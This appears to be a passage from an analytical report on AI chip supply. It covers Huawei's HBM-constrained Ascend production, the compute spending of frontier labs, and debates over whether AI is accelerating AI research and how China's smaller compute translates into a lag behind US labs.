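The 320,000 chips have a combined FP8 peak of 320 EFLOPS, equal to about 250 Vera Rubin racks. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month, so it delivers the same computing power in about eight days.

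These counts assume that every 950DT has 96 GB of memory. With the 144 GB that Xu announced, the same memory supply would be enough for only 213,000 chips, or 26 of the 8,192-chip supernodes. Huawei therefore had a strong reason to sell the 96 GB version first.

Huawei can build far more of its older supernodes than newer ones this year. The 430,000 910Cs would fill about 1,120 CloudMatrix 384 machines. All the 910Cs that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had made by the end of 2025 would fill about 1,590. This supply will also end when the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. The 950PR, which accounts for half of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026, isn't used in the Atlas 950.

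The next chip will make the memory problem worse. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the Ascend 960DT with 288 GB of memory at 9.6 TB/s, three times the capacity and 2.4 times the bandwidth of the 950DT on sale. The memory in this year's 320,000 950DTs would be enough for about 107,000 960DTs, which would fill 26 of the new 4,096-chip supernodes. Each 960DT should be twice as fast as a 950DT in FP8, but there would be only a third as many, so their total computing power would be a third lower. Huawei would need 50% more HBM to match the 950DTs' total.

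### Signs of shortage

The 910C had sold out in China by late August, and Chinese chips still couldn't fully replace the H200 (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000 in September. The 950PR went from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, even though it probably contains no HBM. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT before it went on general sale.

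Its competitors raised prices too. Cambricon, a Beijing company, raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% within two months, and the smaller MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised theirs by similar amounts. Iluvatar doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year and gave it chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself.

Huawei has also asked some customers to find their own HBM for the 960DT, according to Stan. It told them the chip would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which neither company may sell to China. At $4,000 a unit, 288 GB would cost $32,000 with 36 GB units or $48,000 with 24 GB units, so the memory alone could cost more than a complete 950DT does today. Huawei evidently doesn't expect CXMT to meet its needs in early 2027.

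### What could raise China's output

CXMT's yield is the quickest thing to improve, and raising it from 25% to 50% would double the company's HBM output without new equipment. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* calls even CXMT's small first batches of HBM3E a milestone that could ease a key constraint. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* expects mass production as early as 2027.

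Over a longer period, China can add factories. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which Chinese companies start processing 2 million memory wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

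Huawei is also designing its own memory, a custom form of HBM that its researchers will describe at a chip conference in February 2027, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). The memory has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, so each connection can run at half the speed and still deliver the same bandwidth. That would suit a manufacturer that can't match SK Hynix's speeds. The manufacturer bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks, so it can't leave out the bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, only 59% of the five-layer stacks will. Chinese manufacturers also have to make the wafers, so the design helps with speed more than with quantity.

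### Stacking the logic

Huawei's long-term plan for faster chips is LogicFolding, its method of stacking layers of logic. SMIC can make each layer on its existing process. Stacking fits more transistors in the same area without shrinking them. It also lets some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the chip, so the chip can run faster. The layers need very many connections between them, so the manufacturer joins their copper pads directly, a method called hybrid bonding.

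Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and runs up to 13% faster. The first Ascend chip with folded logic, the 990, should follow in 2030. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

Stacking dies is much easier for phone chips than for AI chips. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of all stacked pairs would have two working dies. At the same defect density, only about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones avoids much of this loss, but a failed bond then wastes two good dies. Stacked AI chips are also harder to cool, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps 10.

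China has some advantages here. Its companies have packaged chips for the rest of the world for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. US export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But the controls do cover some of the tools used to make the vertical connections that chips with three or more layers need.

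LogicFolding won't help Huawei build more supernodes this decade, because a folded chip uses more of SMIC's silicon and needs at least as much memory. It could matter after 2030 if Chinese HBM is plentiful and chip speed has become the limit, as Epoch AI expects. Huawei also hopes to stack memory directly on logic. Data now enters and leaves a die at its edges, and doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of the edges. Stacking would allow connections across the whole face of the die, so their number would grow in proportion to the area for arithmetic.

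### Other Chinese chipmakers

China also gets accelerators from Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which are all increasing production. A supernode built from their chips would serve a Chinese AI company just as well, but these companies need HBM from the same suppliers as Huawei. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Huawei gets about two-thirds of all Chinese HBM. If the others got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, China as a whole would make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents from its own HBM that year, compared with Huawei's 1 million.

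## How far hardware supply sets the pace of frontier AI

Western AI companies are also short of chips, although they have far more than Chinese companies do. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make all year. How much a chip shortage slows the best models depends on how far better methods can replace hardware.

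### How fast compute and efficiency are growing

The amount of computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six times, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The trend is less certain for the past year or so, because the leading companies no longer publish enough to estimate it well. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025.

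The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take months to install.

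Training compute has grown faster than the chip supply because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and the leading labs have taken a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power, for example, has grown about fourfold a year. Neither trend can last. A company that trains one model for too long would do better to start later with newer chips and methods, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach the useful limit of about nine months around 2027. Once both trends end, training compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

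Companies also get more out of each chip. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one's score. Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range of two to 50 times. Published estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times, because researchers often don't know how much computation a model took and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old and new models. In one fairly clean comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with the same compute as GPT-3, did much better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

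Some of this gain also depends on compute. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, but this is a very long extrapolation because the experiment stopped at 10^18. A company that stopped building larger models would miss such gains.

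### What the labs use their chips for

The final training run is a small part of a lab's work. Denain and Wu point out that labs also run experiments at many scales, generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

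Epoch AI uses press reports that put Anthropic's total 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for training models. The rest includes the cost of staff and of serving customers. Anthropic's compute bill has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter and is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

Anthropic and OpenAI are together spending more than they planned. In April they expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them in 2026 to train and run their models, according to Kim (2026). Anthropic's bills for the first three quarters come to about $19 billion, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion this year, according to Epoch AI. That total of about $69 billion already exceeds the April figure, and it excludes Anthropic's fourth quarter.

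### What limits supply in late 2026

The shortage shows up first in prices. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, even though the performance per dollar of new chips improves by about 49% a year. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent one data centre and part of another. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

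Labs have also rationed their services. Kim reports that in April heavy users reached their limits after a few prompts and began planning their workdays around peak hours. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the big cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand.

Money does not seem to be the immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a project it announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. Investors charge 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. The higher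 rate adds at most $124 million a year, which is small compared with a compute bill of $10 billion a quarter. Developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to build the data centres, and Google offered similar protection on that debt.

Limited access to power delays individual sites, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A lab that needs capacity sooner has to rent it from someone else or, like xAI, bring in its own gas turbines.

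Chip production itself has three possible limits, which are hard to separate from outside:

- **HBM.** Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips this year needs about 47 million stacks of memory, at eight per chip. If Google's chips also have eight each, Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter used another 6.4 million. The clearest sign of strain is Nvidia's cut to the planned memory bandwidth of its Rubin GPU.
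- **Advanced packaging.** The largest packages TSMC plans for 2028 have about 2.5 times the area of this year's. By area, a standard wafer has room for 15 of the smaller packages but only five of the larger ones, so packaging capacity has to grow even if the number of chips doesn't.
- **Leading-edge wafers.** TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, so a company that wants more wafers has to compete with the others for them.

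When the bank Nomura cut its forecast for Rubin deliveries, it blamed production constraints, which could mean any of these. The evidence for memory is the most direct, but it concerns speed more than quantity. The prices and rationing do show that the labs would use more chips if they could get them.

### Whether better methods can replace chips

Epoch AI argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas only work in large models. The companies with the most compute can also hire the best researchers. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important methods, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

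But models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better training data is the most likely explanation. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by six points a year. This is good evidence that the pace of progress doesn't depend only on the size of the final training run. It is weaker evidence against total compute setting the pace, because labs also use a lot of compute to produce synthetic data and to let models practise on tasks.

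AI can also speed up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, between August and October 2026. METR's staff looked at internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

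The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

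### Whether research itself needs compute

Even if AI does more of the research, chip supply could still limit its pace, because experiments need chips to run on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through what METR's estimate implies. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. If capability grows twice as fast as before while training compute grows at the same rate, efficiency must be improving two to three times as fast.

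Improving efficiency takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with a fixed supply of compute, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make efficiency grow two to three times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Kwa (2026) instead uses the amount of code written. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that, if the code is of similar quality, coding agents alone at least double what a researcher gets done. This is compatible with Cotra's figure but doesn't confirm it.

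In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR overstates AI's contribution to that acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Allowing for growth in experiment compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

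Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the number of chips stays fixed, researchers must do 3.5 times as much work to double the pace of progress. If compute for experiments also doubles, they need to do only twice as much. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records, but the company's fourfold yearly growth in compute spending makes the inference plausible.

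The formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer chips. If some experiments have to be large, more ideas may eventually stop helping. Epoch AI considers how strong this limit is to be one of the main open questions about AI progress.

AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a lab with few chips can run fewer of them and has less compute for their experiments. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month.

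### What a tenth of the compute should mean for China

China offers a test of how much compute matters. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, has gone to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The gap between individual companies can be larger, as in 2025, when Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

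Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute, and methods become three times as efficient each year. If the lab's compute never grows, it can match today's best model once doing so takes a tenth of the computation it takes now, which will be in log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, years.

But a lab's compute normally grows, which shortens the wait. If both labs use equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the lag in years is log(compute gap) / log(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency gain). The table gives the lag in months.

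| Efficiency gain per year | A tenth of the compute, not growing | A tenth of the compute, growing 5× a year | A fiftieth of the compute, growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| 10× | 12 | 7 | 12 |

The measured lag is at the short end of this range. In October Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best model with freely available weights on its index of hacking and other cyber skills. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Chinese models had also not fallen far behind on Epoch AI's general index by April.

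A lag of six to seven months is therefore much less surprising than the two-year figure suggests. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute should produce a lag of almost exactly that length. However, Z.ai has less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 used about a fiftieth of the computation used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Gaps of that size should produce a lag of a year or more, so something else is probably helping Chinese labs.

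### Why Chinese models are closer than their compute suggests

Copying other labs' methods helps explain why Chinese labs aren't further behind, but it can't make the lag shorter than the table predicts, because the table already assumes that they have the same methods as the leaders. Labs can copy methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, which are often easier to find because the labs publish them.

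Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is more promising because it mainly helps the lab that is behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The method doesn't take much data. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut compute fourfold, a fiftyfold gap would shrink to 12.5-fold, and the predicted lag would fall to between eight and 11 months.

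Benchmarks can make distilled models look better than they are. DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3% on the mathematics test MATH and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model scores 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA Diamond. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts. The six-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills comes from Epoch AI's comparison of publicly available models, but American labs have stronger models they haven't released.

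Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI's 10% figure counts chips by the country they end up in, so it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore and makes the national gap look larger than it is. This omission doesn't explain Z.ai's position, though, because the comparison with Anthropic is based on compute spending, which should include rent.

Finally, a few Chinese labs could have a large share of the country's chips. China's tenth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 is about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.7 million Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had. One company with all of those chips could have trained models as large as OpenAI's. But ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many others share them, and much of the capacity runs services other than frontier models. The leading US labs also use only part of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic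 and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Growth in the labs' own compute probably explains most of the difference between two years and six months. Distillation can plausibly explain much of the rest, and flattering benchmarks some of it. Compute still matters, and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

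### The best model and the number of people who can use it

A shortage of chips limits the use of AI more than it limits the size of a single training run. Excluding the 950PR, which is poorly suited to training, Huawei's 2026 chip output is about 490,000 H100-equivalents. At 30% utilisation, these chips could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in about 40 days. China could therefore complete a training run that large if one company had all of these chips and could keep them working together.

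The company would still need chips for experiments before the training run and for serving users afterwards. Training happens once per model, but serving takes more chips as the number of users and agents grows. At the speed MiniMax reports for its M4 model, all of this year's 950DTs could serve about 5 million people or agents at once, each receiving 100 tokens per second. An agent that works around the clock would use its share of that capacity all day.

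China is less far behind in serving models than in computing power, because decode depends on memory bandwidth. The chips Huawei makes this year have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, but up to 8% of the memory bandwidth. The true bandwidth share is lower, because the 8% is calculated as if every Nvidia chip had the 8 TB/s of a Blackwell GPU, and Rubin has more than twice that.

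Better memory and faster links are also increasing how much AI use the world's chips can serve. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Demand has grown even faster, so companies with the best models still ration them. A lab can publish a model that nearly matches the leaders' and still be unable to offer it to many people.

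The number of agents a lab can run may eventually affect the quality of its models as well. If AI does more of the research, the labs with the most chips can run the most research agents. Epoch AI expects this effect to grow over the next few years and says it could widen the gap between labs even if their shares of compute stay the same.

### What could change by 2030

OpenAI and Anthropic had an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows.

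Companies will spend about $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres by 2027. To keep up fourfold annual growth after that, with chips improving by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold each year, reaching about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

A financial downturn could slow the growth of compute a great deal without stopping it, because better chips would keep adding capacity even if spending stopped rising. If the world's stock of compute triples in 2026 and spending then stays flat, the stock would reach about nine times its end-2026 size by the end of 2030, assuming operators keep their old chips running. If the capacity added each year instead kept growing by a factor of 2.5, the stock would reach about 43 times its end-2026 size.

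For now, the labs' income supports more building. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. The companies behind Anthropic's TPU loan want to finance more than 20 GW of similar projects by the end of 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice what Colossus 2 has today.

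Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research are much less settled. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling, is already about halfway to a tripling, although it covers one company and uses a different measure. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding and compute for experiments doesn't run short, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Tadepalli is right that this compute drives much of the acceleration, governments could slow it by limiting the chips labs use for research.
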